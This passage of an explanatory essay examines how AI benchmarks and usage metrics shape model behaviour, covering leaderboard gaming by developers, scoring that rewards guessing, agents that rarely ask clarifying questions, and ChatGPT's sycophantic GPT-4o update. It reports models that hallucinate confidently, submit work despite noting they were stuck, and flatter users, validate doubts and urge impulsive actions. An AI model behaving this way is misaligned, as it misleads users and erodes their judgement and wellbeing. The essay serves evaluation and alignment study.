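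Even with full access, tune-before-test would measure something slightly different from what most customers buy. A company that plans to train a model on its own documents may want to know how well the model adapts. But someone who opens ChatGPT gets the model as released, so a model that does well only after 3,000 extra training steps is no use to them. Tune-before-test therefore seems more useful for comparing open models in research than for the launch scores of commercial products.

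### Submitting the same model more than once

On leaderboards that rely on votes, a developer can improve its chances without tuning. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies developers that publicly enter several identical or nearly identical versions of a model. As with private testing, the developer benefits from whichever version gets the luckiest score. Fleisig and colleagues studied a different tactic, raising one model's rank by entering irrelevant models.

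If ten developers each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them enters five copies, its chance rises to 5 in 14, or 36%. Hays and colleagues prove more generally that, when models differ in quality and there are enough votes and competing models, a developer whose model has a real but uncertain chance of coming first does better by entering another copy.

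They also simulated the effect with Arena's scores from January 1, 2026. A single copy could raise some models by around eight places on average on the rankings for coding, expert questions and longer conversations. Those rankings had fewer than 30 votes per pair of models, so luck mattered a lot. The gains were much smaller on the main text ranking, which has more votes. They were close to zero for the very best models on every ranking, so copying helps a developer in the crowded middle more than one competing for first place.

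The proofs assume that votes follow Arena's statistical model exactly. This favours Arena, because real voters are less consistent. The proofs also assume that all models enter at once and that every pair receives the same number of votes. On the real leaderboard, models arrive one at a time, and a developer can see how one version does before entering the next.

Hays and colleagues propose a remedy called You-Rank-We-Rank, which requires each developer to rank its own models. If a model scores higher than one its developer ranked above it, the leaderboard lowers its score to match. Suppose a developer enters two copies of a model and ranks the first higher. If the first scores 1040 and the second 1060, the second copy's score drops to 1040. If the scores are reversed, the first copy keeps its 1060. The developer's best score is always the first copy's score, so entering the second copy doesn't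 give it another chance at a higher one.

In the simulations, this rule removed nearly all the gain from copying and made the ranking more accurate, unless developers were very poor judges of their own models. Unlike tune-before-test, it doesn't require access to a model's inner workings, so a leaderboard could apply it to closed models immediately. However, a developer might rank its models dishonestly to protect one that could lead a separate ranking, such as the one for open models. It could also enter copies one after another and name each new copy as its best until one scored well by chance.

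### How many datasets a developer would have to train on

Many benchmarks combine results from several datasets. Gordienko and colleagues asked how many of these datasets a developer would have to train a model on to put it in first place. They treated the benchmark as an election in which each dataset is a voter that ranks the models. Training a model on a dataset is then like bribing a voter to rank that model first.

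The answer depends heavily on how the benchmark combines its results. Gordienko and colleagues calculated it for all 22 models on MMLU and all 4,507 models on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. The table gives the number of datasets for the median model.

| Rule for choosing the leader | MMLU, 57 subjects | BIG-Bench Hard, 24 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
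| Highest median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Matches or beats each rival on at least half the datasets | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Highest mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

A model's win rate on a dataset is the share of models it matches or beats, and its mean win rate is the average over all datasets.

An average score is easier to manipulate than a mean win rate because a few large gains can make up for deficits in other subjects. A model that trails by 2 points on average across 57 subjects needs 114 more points in total, so it can close the gap by gaining 40 points in each of three subjects. Under mean win rate, a 40-point gain counts only for the number of rivals the model overtakes on that subject.

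Developers of strong models need to cheat less than the developer of a median model, and they have the most to gain. On MMLU, three of the 22 models could rank first by average score with training on at most five subjects, and one of the three was already first. By mean win rate, no model could overtake the existing leader with that much training.

The researchers also prove that finding the cheapest set of datasets to train on is NP-hard under mean win rate, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. This offers little practical protection against tuning for the test, because benchmarks have only a few dozen datasets and the researchers found the exact answer for each model.

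The study assumes that training on a dataset raises the model's score on it to 100% and leaves its other scores unchanged, and that rivals don't respond. The first two assumptions favor a cheating developer, who might need to train on more datasets, but they matter less for comparing rules. The results don't apply to benchmarks with a single set of tasks, such as SWE-bench Verified, but they are relevant to combined scores such as Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index.

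A drawback of mean win rate is that a model's result depends on which other models are on the list. Partly for this reason, one of Stanford's HELM leaderboards switched to average scores in 2025. A benchmark owner who adopts mean win rate to discourage training on the test may make it easier for developers to influence the ranking by entering extra models.

### Tests with hidden parts

A developer can tune precisely only for a test it can predict. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues study an evaluator that knows only some of the tasks that matter to society. If the evaluator announces a fixed set of tasks, the developer does best by working on those alone. No scoring rule can guarantee good performance on the tasks left out.

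In their alternative, the evaluator draws a task at random from a hidden collection. The developer then does best by improving on every task it thinks might come up, with more effort on the likelier ones. Truong and colleagues prove that the loss to society, compared with the best possible model, is at most

4 × *B* × *d*.

Here *B* is the largest difference in score that two models can have on any task. The distance between the mix of tasks the developer expects on the test and the mix that reflects how much each task really matters is *d*, which runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. If the two mixes match, the loss is zero. But if scores run from 0 to 1, the loss can't exceed 1, so the guarantee adds nothing once *d* reaches 0.25.

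The effect of keeping a test secret depends on what developers believe. Suppose an evaluator can test only coding and mathematics, but users also care whether a model asks useful questions. Secrecy encourages developers to work on that skill only if they wrongly suspect that the test might cover it. They will probably stop suspecting this after seeing several rounds of the test.

Truong and colleagues include this in their model by repeating the test. After *t* rounds that each reveal *k* tasks, their limit on the loss is proportional to *kt* / (*kt* + *N*), where *N* is the number of tasks in existence. With 400 tasks and eight revealed per round, the limit reaches half its maximum after 50 rounds. The evaluator could slow this growth by revealing fewer tasks, but the scores would become noisier. Halving the typical error takes about four times as many tasks.

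The evaluator can also use complaints and audits to find gaps in the test, then change what it covers. In a simulation based on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the loss kept growing over 200 rounds when the evaluator made no corrections. When it shifted 10% or 20% of the test's weight towards neglected areas each round, the loss rose at first and then fell. Real evaluators may struggle to keep up. Truong and colleagues note that HELM added only about 20 benchmarks in five years.

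It is also hard to keep test questions secret when the model is closed. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken*, Truong and colleagues point out that an evaluator has to send its questions through the developer's own service, where the developer can record them. Each round of testing therefore needs either new questions or a promise from the developer not to keep the old ones.

One proposal is to keep the questions and answers private while publishing what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. Outsiders could then judge whether the test makes sense, and developers couldn't memorise the answers. But this conflicts with the reasoning in *Strategic Evaluation*, because a developer that knows which skills the test covers also knows which ones it can neglect. Hiding the questions therefore protects well against contamination but much less well against developers neglecting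 untested skills.

### Repeated contests and reputation

Developers release models repeatedly, so a company that tunes for one release may provoke its rivals to tune for the next. In the earlier example, suppose A and B are equally likely to have the better model at each release, again by 2 points. If neither ever tunes, each earns an average of 5 per release, compared with 1 if they race at random as described.

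A developer that breaks a truce on tuning for the test when it has the weaker model gains almost 8 immediately, but loses an average of 4 at every later release. Keeping the truce is more profitable if the developer values income from the next release at least two-thirds as much as the same income now. Companies that release models every few months are probably patient enough for that.

However, a truce works only if developers can detect cheating. If rivals notice tuning only a quarter of the time, the required value rises from two-thirds to eight-ninths. Outsiders often can't see any evidence of tuning, so the real chance of detection may be even lower. Every serious competitor must also take part, but a developer that always has the weaker model gains nothing from a truce, and a newcomer has no record of restraint to protect.

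Concern for its reputation among customers can keep a developer from tuning even without a truce. If B's tuning has a 20% chance of exposure, and exposure would cost more than 40 in lost business, B expects to lose more than the 8 it could gain. The threat of exposure is most credible when outsiders can test the released model, as Arena did with Llama 4 Maverick. The threat is weaker for a closed model with slightly inflated scores, because disappointed customers can't easily tell whether the developer tuned the model for the test or their own work is harder than the test.

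Repeat business probably discourages outright deception more than it discourages ordinary tuning. Since many buyers run their own trials, an established supplier with long-term customers can tune somewhat less. A newcomer that needs a high rank just to get a trial has more to gain from tuning and less to lose.

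## What do one-shot tests reward, and what do they leave out?

Tuning a model to a test does the most harm where the test differs from what users need. Critics say that popular tests reward finishing a task in one attempt without human help (claim 4), and that developers therefore put less effort into qualities the tests don't measure (claim 5). Anyone can check claim 4 by reading the tests' scoring rules, but claim 5 is harder to check because a weakness in current models may have causes other than the tests.

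### A typical test item

On SWE-bench Verified, the model works alone from a written bug report, and hidden tests check only its finished repair. Exam-style benchmarks such as GPQA are simpler, with one question and one graded answer. In both cases, the model gets all the information at the start, has nobody to consult while it works, and is graded only on the final result.

Under these rules, several things that a good colleague does earn no points:

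- asking what the customer meant
- admitting doubt about the answer
- keeping the work short, clear and easy for a person to check
- stopping early to report that the task is impossible as described

Benchmark makers have legitimate reasons to leave out live users. A test should treat every model alike and cost little to run, which is difficult when a person takes part. Benchmark makers also treat vague task descriptions as defects, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified. Removing vague tasks is reasonable if the model has nobody to ask, but it also removes the tasks where asking would have helped.

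### The arithmetic of guessing

Language models sometimes state plausible falsehoods with confidence, which researchers call hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that ordinary scoring encourages this. If a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, then a model with only a 20% chance of being right averages 0.2 points by answering and 0 by admitting doubt. Under this scoring, guessing has the higher expected score whenever the model has any chance of being right.

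Suppose two models can answer the same 60 of 100 questions and have a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If one answers "I don't know" to the remaining 40 and the other guesses, the first scores 60, while the second gets about 70 right and 30 wrong and ranks higher.

Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold *t*, telling the model what it is, and deducting *t* / (1 − *t*) points for each error. A model with confidence *p* then expects

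*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* / (1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*) / (1 − *t*)

points from answering, which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*.

| Threshold *t* | Penalty per error | 20% sure | 60% sure | 80% sure | 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.2 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −7.0 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

(The 2025 paper gives the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3.) With a penalty of 1, the guessing model in the example drops to 40 points and the other model stays at 60.

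The researchers checked ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and SWE-bench. Nine grade answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for admitting doubt. The tenth, WildBench, scores answers from 1 to 10, but it may still score an admission of doubt lower than a passable answer containing falsehoods.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, gives a real example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, but its accuracy was slightly lower. When the instructions stated how errors would count, GPT-5-mini became the more accurate model because it now guessed when wrong answers carried no penalty.

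The researchers also tried a simple remedy on four leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered each question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. This reduced errors in every model but also lowered accuracy, so a developer that looked only at accuracy would reject it.

Most of the researchers worked at OpenAI, which might prefer to blame the tests for its models' mistakes, but that doesn't affect the arithmetic. How far developers give in to this pressure is less certain. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though its caution lowered its accuracy on SimpleQA. Developers can also train models to decline to answer more often. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly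 in larger models.

### When a question is worth asking

A one-shot test can reward guessing what an ambiguous request means, even when asking would save the user more time. Suppose a user asks for a program, and the model is 60% sure which of two versions the user wants. The right version would save the user 60 minutes, and the wrong one would take 30 minutes to discover and undo. Guessing then saves an average of 0.6 × 60 − 0.4 × 30 = 24 minutes. If answering a question takes the user two minutes, asking saves 58. On a benchmark that gives one point for the right version and has nobody to answer questions, guessing earns 0.6 points on average and asking earns none.

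In general, a question is worth asking if its cost to the user is less than

(1 − *p*) × (*V* + *L*),

where *p* is the model's confidence, *V* is the value of the right result and *L* is the loss from a wrong one. Here the limit is 36 minutes. If the user is in a meeting and the delay would cost 40 minutes, the model should guess. If the model is 95% sure, the limit falls to four and a half minutes.

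The best policy therefore depends on the user's situation, and an agent that asks about everything would be almost as annoying as one that never asks. But a developer that trains only for the benchmark has no reason to teach its model the difference. (A customer who pays by the token also pays for both the wrong version and its replacement.)

### Do agents ask when they lack information?

For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) at the data company Scale AI took 150 software tasks and 150 database tasks from existing benchmarks and hid three to five necessary details in each. Some details were missing, some ambiguous, and some contradicted others. One database task asked for a count of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick".

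Most of these gaps appear only once the agent starts work. The agent can question a simulated colleague, played by another language model, which supplies a detail if the question targets it and otherwise replies "irrelevant question". The table shows the share of tasks each model solved within three attempts, both when it was given all the details at the start and when it had to ask for them.

| Model | Database, all details | Database, must ask | Software, all details | Software, must ask |
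|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

GPT-5.3-Codex rarely asked questions and resolved only 14% of the gaps in the database tasks. Gemini resolved 59%, but almost two thirds of its questions were irrelevant. Claude sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but still submitted its work.

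Scores fall so steeply partly because of how the researchers built the test. They kept only tasks that models almost never solved without asking, and an agent has to resolve every gap to pass. An agent that resolved each of four gaps 80% of the time would still pass only about 41% of tasks in one attempt. The results show that these models asked too little when they needed to, but the test doesn't measure how often real requests contain such gaps.

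Training can improve a model's ability to ask useful questions. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, a fairly small open model, on 120 tasks. The model gained 0.3 points for each question that targeted a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. It also received a reward at the end based on the share of gaps it had found. It became better at asking questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa. This fits claim 5, since developers probably had not worked very hard on a weakness that a small experiment could reduce.

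But a follow-up, *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026), suggests another explanation. The researchers ran the same kind of task in commercial coding tools, most of which have a built-in way to ask the user questions. With default settings, Codex running GPT-5.5 solved 7% of tasks within three attempts, and Claude Code running Opus 4.7 solved 3%. The researchers then added a separate tool for asking and tried different instructions, such as a warning that the agent would fail if it didn't ask. Codex rose to 53% and Claude Code to 15%, both still well below their results with full information.

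The lack of questions came partly from the software and instructions around the models, which in some tools strongly discouraged or prevented the agent from asking once it had started writing code. Developers may have added these restrictions because programmers had complained about interruptions. If so, the cause is customer demand, not the benchmarks. These models also predate GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI says asks focused questions.

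### Conversations and joint work

Most tests give a model all its instructions at once, although people often give them bit by bit. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) compared 15 models on six kinds of task, giving them the instructions either all at once or over several turns. Performance was 39% lower on average when the instructions arrived gradually. The models tended to fill gaps with assumptions, attempt a full solution too early, and then rely on that attempt even after the user had supplied more information. Most of the drop came from lower reliability. The models' best conversations were only somewhat worse, but the gap between their best and worst grew a lot.

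The models' own earlier answers cause part of the drop in performance. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) repeated the experiment with school mathematics problems but removed the model's past replies from its input, and performance partly recovered. When those replies were left in, a detail the model had invented early on could carry through to the final answer.

A person can do more than supply missing instructions, for example by reacting to a draft. *Task Completion Agents are Not Ideal Collaborators* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues against judging agents on one-shot task completion. It proposes collaborative effort scaling, which measures how much the result improves as the user puts in more effort.

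In one experiment, agents planned trips with a simulated user, played by GPT-4o, who knew the traveller's preferences. The two could exchange messages and edit the plan for up to 30 rounds. The score averaged two pass rates, one for common sense and one for meeting the user's requirements. One version of the agent simply worked with the user, while another first considered at each stage whether to consult the user.

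| Model | Working alone | Final plan with user | Final plan with user, deciding first whether to consult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 61.7 | 67.2 | 66.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57.2 | 44.1 | 63.7 |
| GPT-4o | 51.8 | 47.9 | 49.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.2 | 49.6 | 49.8 |

GPT-4o produced worse plans with help from someone who knew what the traveller wanted than it did alone. The researchers found that GPT-4o and Llama often got stuck repeating the same actions. The plans improved mostly in the first five rounds or so, then stopped getting better.

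The study tested four models, all now old, on one kind of task and without real people. Its results also give some support to one-shot tests. Claude 4 Sonnet was the best model working alone and gained from the user with either version of the agent, while its predecessor gained only with the more careful version. General progress may therefore improve collaboration too, even if no headline score measures it.

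### What happens to the person in charge

Users are also supposed to catch an agent's mistakes, but Mitchell and colleagues argue that current agents make people worse at this. An agent produces plans, tool calls and reasoning faster than anyone can read them. It asks for permission so often that the user starts approving requests without looking. The user also gets less practice at the work, and so becomes less able to spot an error or take over. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983, in which operators become less prepared for a machine's failures as the machine does more of the work.

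Mitchell and colleagues add that the problem may reinforce itself. Developers train models partly on people's ratings, and tired or overtrusting raters tend to reward answers that sound fluent and confident. Training on those ratings could make models' mistakes harder to notice.

They suggest that agents should present related actions together for review, and that users should sometimes record their own view before seeing the agent's. An employer could also slip in tasks with known answers to check whether staff are still paying attention. None of these practices would raise an agent's score on a test it takes alone, and some would slow the agent down. Counting an agent's questions is also a poor measure of collaboration, since a hundred requests for permission can leave a user less in control than one good question.

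The paper argues for a position and brings together earlier studies of automation, chatbots and coding agents. It doesn't measure whether a different agent design would keep users more alert, or whether benchmark competition led to the current designs. Mitchell and colleagues answer the objections that people will adapt, that better explanations will solve the problem, and that well-aligned models will need less oversight. They don't discuss the objection that developers are simply building what customers pay for, though they cite related early evidence that users may dislike systems that reduce overreliance. If users do dislike them, developers would have a commercial reason to leave out features that reduce overreliance, even without benchmarks.

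### Demonstrations from a single prompt

Launch demonstrations are the clearest example of one-shot tests. Within an hour of GPT-6 Astra's release, according to the blog kuber.studio, the blogger's social media feed filled with the usual examples, including a copy of Minecraft made from one prompt, a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle, and a ball bouncing inside a rotating box. The blogger thinks developers can easily prepare for such famous requests before the next release and would be foolish not to, because nothing else promotes a launch as well. The post gives no evidence that any developer has trained a model for the pelican request.

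Even without preparation, a demonstration can mislead viewers who don't know how many attempts it took. A model that produces a good game 20% of the time has an 89% chance of producing at least one in ten tries. But anyone with access to the model can at least try the same prompt, which most benchmarks don't allow.

Demonstrations also favour guessing, for a different reason from the one Kalai and colleagues describe. Amazon's 31-word request for a chess game left hundreds of decisions open, such as the colours and the layout. Viewers had no particular game in mind, so almost any attractive choice looked right. But a company that orders a booking system needs it to follow particular rules, and a model that guesses at them can produce something that looks finished but doesn't fit the business.

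### How people use chatbots

Defenders of one-shot tests can reply that many users want finished work without a conversation. Shen and colleagues accept that some tasks suit full automation. Converting a document from one format to another needs little discussion, so a one-shot test measures it well.

Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, studied how people used AI in 249,834 conversations from two weeks of April and May 2026 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. Anthropic ran the analysis, using an AI system to label the conversations, and gave the researchers only grouped results. In 72% of conversations the person led and the AI assisted. In 18.2% the AI worked with little or no human input. That share was 58.7% for making presentations and 4.9% for personal medical guidance.

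People evidently still stay in charge of chatbots despite one-shot tests, but the chat format encourages this because a chatbot waits for the user after every answer. The data also exclude Claude Code and Claude Cowork, the Anthropic products in which the AI works alone for longest. If most conversations are human-led, tests without a human represent them poorly, which supports claim 4.

In 41% of the study's conversations, users asked for the whole result at once instead of breaking the work into steps, much as the tests do. But about half of the conversations contained some friction, meaning anything that slowed the user's progress. Of these, 18.8% went wrong because the request was too vague, and another 42% because the request was vague and the model misread it. Together, these two groups make up about 30% of all conversations. A well-timed question might have prevented some of this friction,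 although the study also counts rounds of clarification as friction, so such questions may have caused some of it.

### Do longer tasks remove the bias?

Popular tests now go beyond short exams. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, version 5.0 of its Intelligence Index combines nine tests, and those in which the model uses tools make up 70% of the score. The tool-use tests include office projects that end in finished files, changes to open-source software, and scientific work at a command line.

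Some of the behaviour that used to earn nothing now counts:

- Avoiding false answers on a set of 3,000 knowledge questions is worth 5% of the index.
- In a test of business software worth another 5%, an agent gets no credit for a task if it breaks a safety rule along the way.
- The office projects, worth 15%, get marks for analysis and presentation as well as for completing the task, which may reward work that a person can follow.

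A model that always guessed could lose up to five points, more than the gap between Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 at Astra's launch.

The tests still don't measure whether a model asks the user questions. According to Artificial Analysis's summaries, all nine go from a task to a graded result without a simulated user. Artificial Analysis now lists two tests from the tau-bench family, which do simulate customers, as legacy evaluations. Evaluators often retire benchmarks because leading models have nearly mastered them, so this doesn't necessarily mean that Artificial Analysis considers conversation unimportant.

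Agents on long tasks no longer need to ask some questions, because they can search the files, run the program and find the answers themselves. Exploring also helps them notice what they don't know. Trinh and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 11% of the gaps in a database task when it could read only the description, compared with 61% when it could also explore.

But some information exists only in the customer's head, and a longer task gives the agent more chances to guess it wrong. If a project involves 20 unstated choices and the agent guesses each correctly 95% of the time, it will get all 20 right in 36% of cases. Each mistake may also do more damage, because hours of later work can depend on it. Long autonomous tests have therefore reduced the bias against admitting doubt and leaving clear work, but the bias against asking questions remains, and it matters more as jobs get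 longer.

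## Are chatbots tuned to keep people using them?

Developers of consumer chatbots watch usage figures as well as benchmark scores. People on free or flat-rate plans bring in money through subscriptions or adverts rather than by buying tokens, so revenue depends on their coming back. For these products, claim 3 is about engagement, and critics suspect developers of making chatbots flatter people so that they return. Researchers call this excessive agreement or praise sycophancy. The best evidence concerns ChatGPT, partly because OpenAI withdrew a flattering version in 2025 and explained what had gone wrong.

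### How users' approval shapes a model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates ChatGPT. OpenAI first trains a model on examples of good answers, then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

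Users' opinions can affect the result in several ways:

- **Ratings.** Users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the developer turns the clicks into a reward signal.
- **Comparisons.** People choose between two answers, much as voters do on Arena. Developers often train a second model, called a preference model, to predict these choices, and use its predictions as a reward.
- **Live trials.** The developer gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their ratings, choices and usage with other users'. Engineers call this an A/B test.

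Live trials help a company decide which version of a model everyone gets, though they don't train the model. If the company builds many versions and releases the one people return to most, it is selecting for return visits, even if no reward signal measures them.

Flattery can emerge from this process without anyone wanting it. Suppose a user describes a business plan with a serious flaw, and the main reward signal scores a candid answer 0.30 points above a flattering one. Engineers then make three changes, each of which gives users' approval a little more weight and moves the balance 0.12 points towards flattery. With any one change, the candid answer still leads by 0.18 points, so engineers who tested each change separately would see nothing wrong. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.06 points, and training starts to favour it.

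### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI believes something similar happened to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released an update that combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI, each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

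The update generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, which cover mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and users in the live trial liked it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some of the expert testers who chat with each model before launch said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Despite these concerns, OpenAI released the update because of "the positive signals from the users who tried out the model". It later called this the wrong decision.

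By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that GPT‑4o was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. In a fuller account on May 2, it added that problems with a model's behaviour could now block a launch even when the live trial looked good.

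Return visits feature more prominently in later reporting. For the New York Times, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had made many versions of the update, kept a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety, and tried those on users. Four employees said that users preferred the answers from the winning version, called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI's own accounts list usage among the measures in a live trial, but they don't mention that HH increased return visits.

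The accounts also differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up an internal channel to discuss it. If they are right, OpenAI overrode a more specific warning than it has admitted. It could also have had a test ready, since Anthropic had developed one for sycophancy in 2022.

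The restored version, from late March, was also too flattering. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company didn't want to restore an even earlier version because it would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. This is an example of the trade-off in claim 5, because OpenAI kept abilities it could measure and accepted some sycophancy, which it had no launch test for.

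### Do people prefer flattery?

The live trial suggested that people like a flattering chatbot. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two experiments, participants imagined being in a conflict in which online readers had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their actions. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds. The table shows how much the approving replies changed participants' answers, in points on scales that run up to 7.

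| Outcome | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, stated author varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

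The approving replies left people more certain and less willing to apologise, yet people rated those replies higher. A developer that selected for any of ratings, trust or return visits would have chosen the approving chatbot, which endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI lowered their trust in it but didn't reduce its effect on their judgement.

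The comparison probably overstates how much people prefer flattery. In the 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues, the other chatbot in the live chat had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Few people enjoy being treated that way, and a tactful, balanced chatbot might have earned ratings as high as the flattering one. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. Participants also only predicted whether they would return. When OpenAI released HH to everyone, its most vocal users complained almost immediately, so blatant flattery can drive some people away.

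Ratings from real conversations show a similar conflict between approval and benefit. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an AI system to search 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own values or take over personal decisions, for example by scripting every message to a romantic partner. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, distorted beliefs about reality, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

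In a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of these distortions received more thumbs-up than average. Ratings were also above average where users appeared to have already adopted a false belief. They were well below average where the AI had apparently already distorted a user's actions or value judgements, often because the user expressed regret. Users who don't know they have been misled can't mark a conversation down for it. The users who leave ratings may not be typical, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer.

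However, a bias in raw ratings doesn't have to reach the finished model. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers. They generated 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to invite the harmful behaviour, then had the preference model choose among them. The rate of harmful answers didn't change substantially when the model had more answers to choose from. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, whose models the study examined, and their automatic grader was inconsistent. Still, the result suggests a developer can remove much of the pull towards flattery, though this preference model didn't actively discourage it.

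### Return visits as a goal

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) said that the company did not measure success by time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product was often a sign that it had worked. The company did track how often people came back, which it treated as a sign that they found ChatGPT useful.

People may return to a chatbot because it is useful or because they have become dependent on it. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. MIT Media Lab cautions that this is a correlation, and unhappy people may use chatbots more. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. These cases show how serious the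 harm can be, but not how many would have happened with a less flattering model.

OpenAI took several steps that could have reduced use. It withdrew HH although its results in the live trial had been favourable, and it added reminders to take a break during long sessions. In August 2025 it made GPT-5 the default, a model that validated users less and challenged delusional thinking. Outside researchers found that GPT-5 handled mental health problems better than GPT-4o, but they measured its responses to distress rather than how much it flattered users.

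The improvement was weaker in long conversations, where GPT-5 could miss harmful patterns that built up over many exchanges. Tests of single answers can also miss these patterns. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, Jittham (2026) asked six older models whether hotel reviews were genuine, then contradicted each answer. All six became 3.5 to 8.5 percentage points less accurate as they gave up correct answers to agree with the user.

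Some users found GPT-5 cold, and in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange". According to four employees, Turley told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI also let customers choose a friendlier personality. This is strong evidence for claim 3, that the company works to increase use. It doesn't show that the company tried to reach the goal by bringing back flattery, since a faster or more capable chatbot would also attract users.

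OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026 despite protests from people who were attached to it. OpenAI gave up little usage by doing so, because only 0.1% of users still chose the model daily, which Fortune (2026) estimated to be about 100,000 people.

### What advertising changes

In early 2026 OpenAI began showing adverts to American users on its free plan and its $8-a-month plan. By August the adverts were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), and ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users. That is less than $1 per user per year, or about two cents a week. This average includes people who see no adverts, so those who do see them bring in more on average.

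At these rates, OpenAI has little reason to encourage long, aimless conversations. If GPT-6 Astra costs 7.5 cents to generate 10,000 tokens, as in the earlier example, two cents pays for fewer than 3,000. Two cents buys more tokens from cheaper models, but a heavy user of the free plan can still easily cost more than the adverts earn. Usage limits have been one way to contain that cost, and OpenAI's announcement, quoted by Willison (2026), promised "fewer usage limits" with advertising. As adverts earn more, OpenAI will have less financial reason to discourage heavy use.

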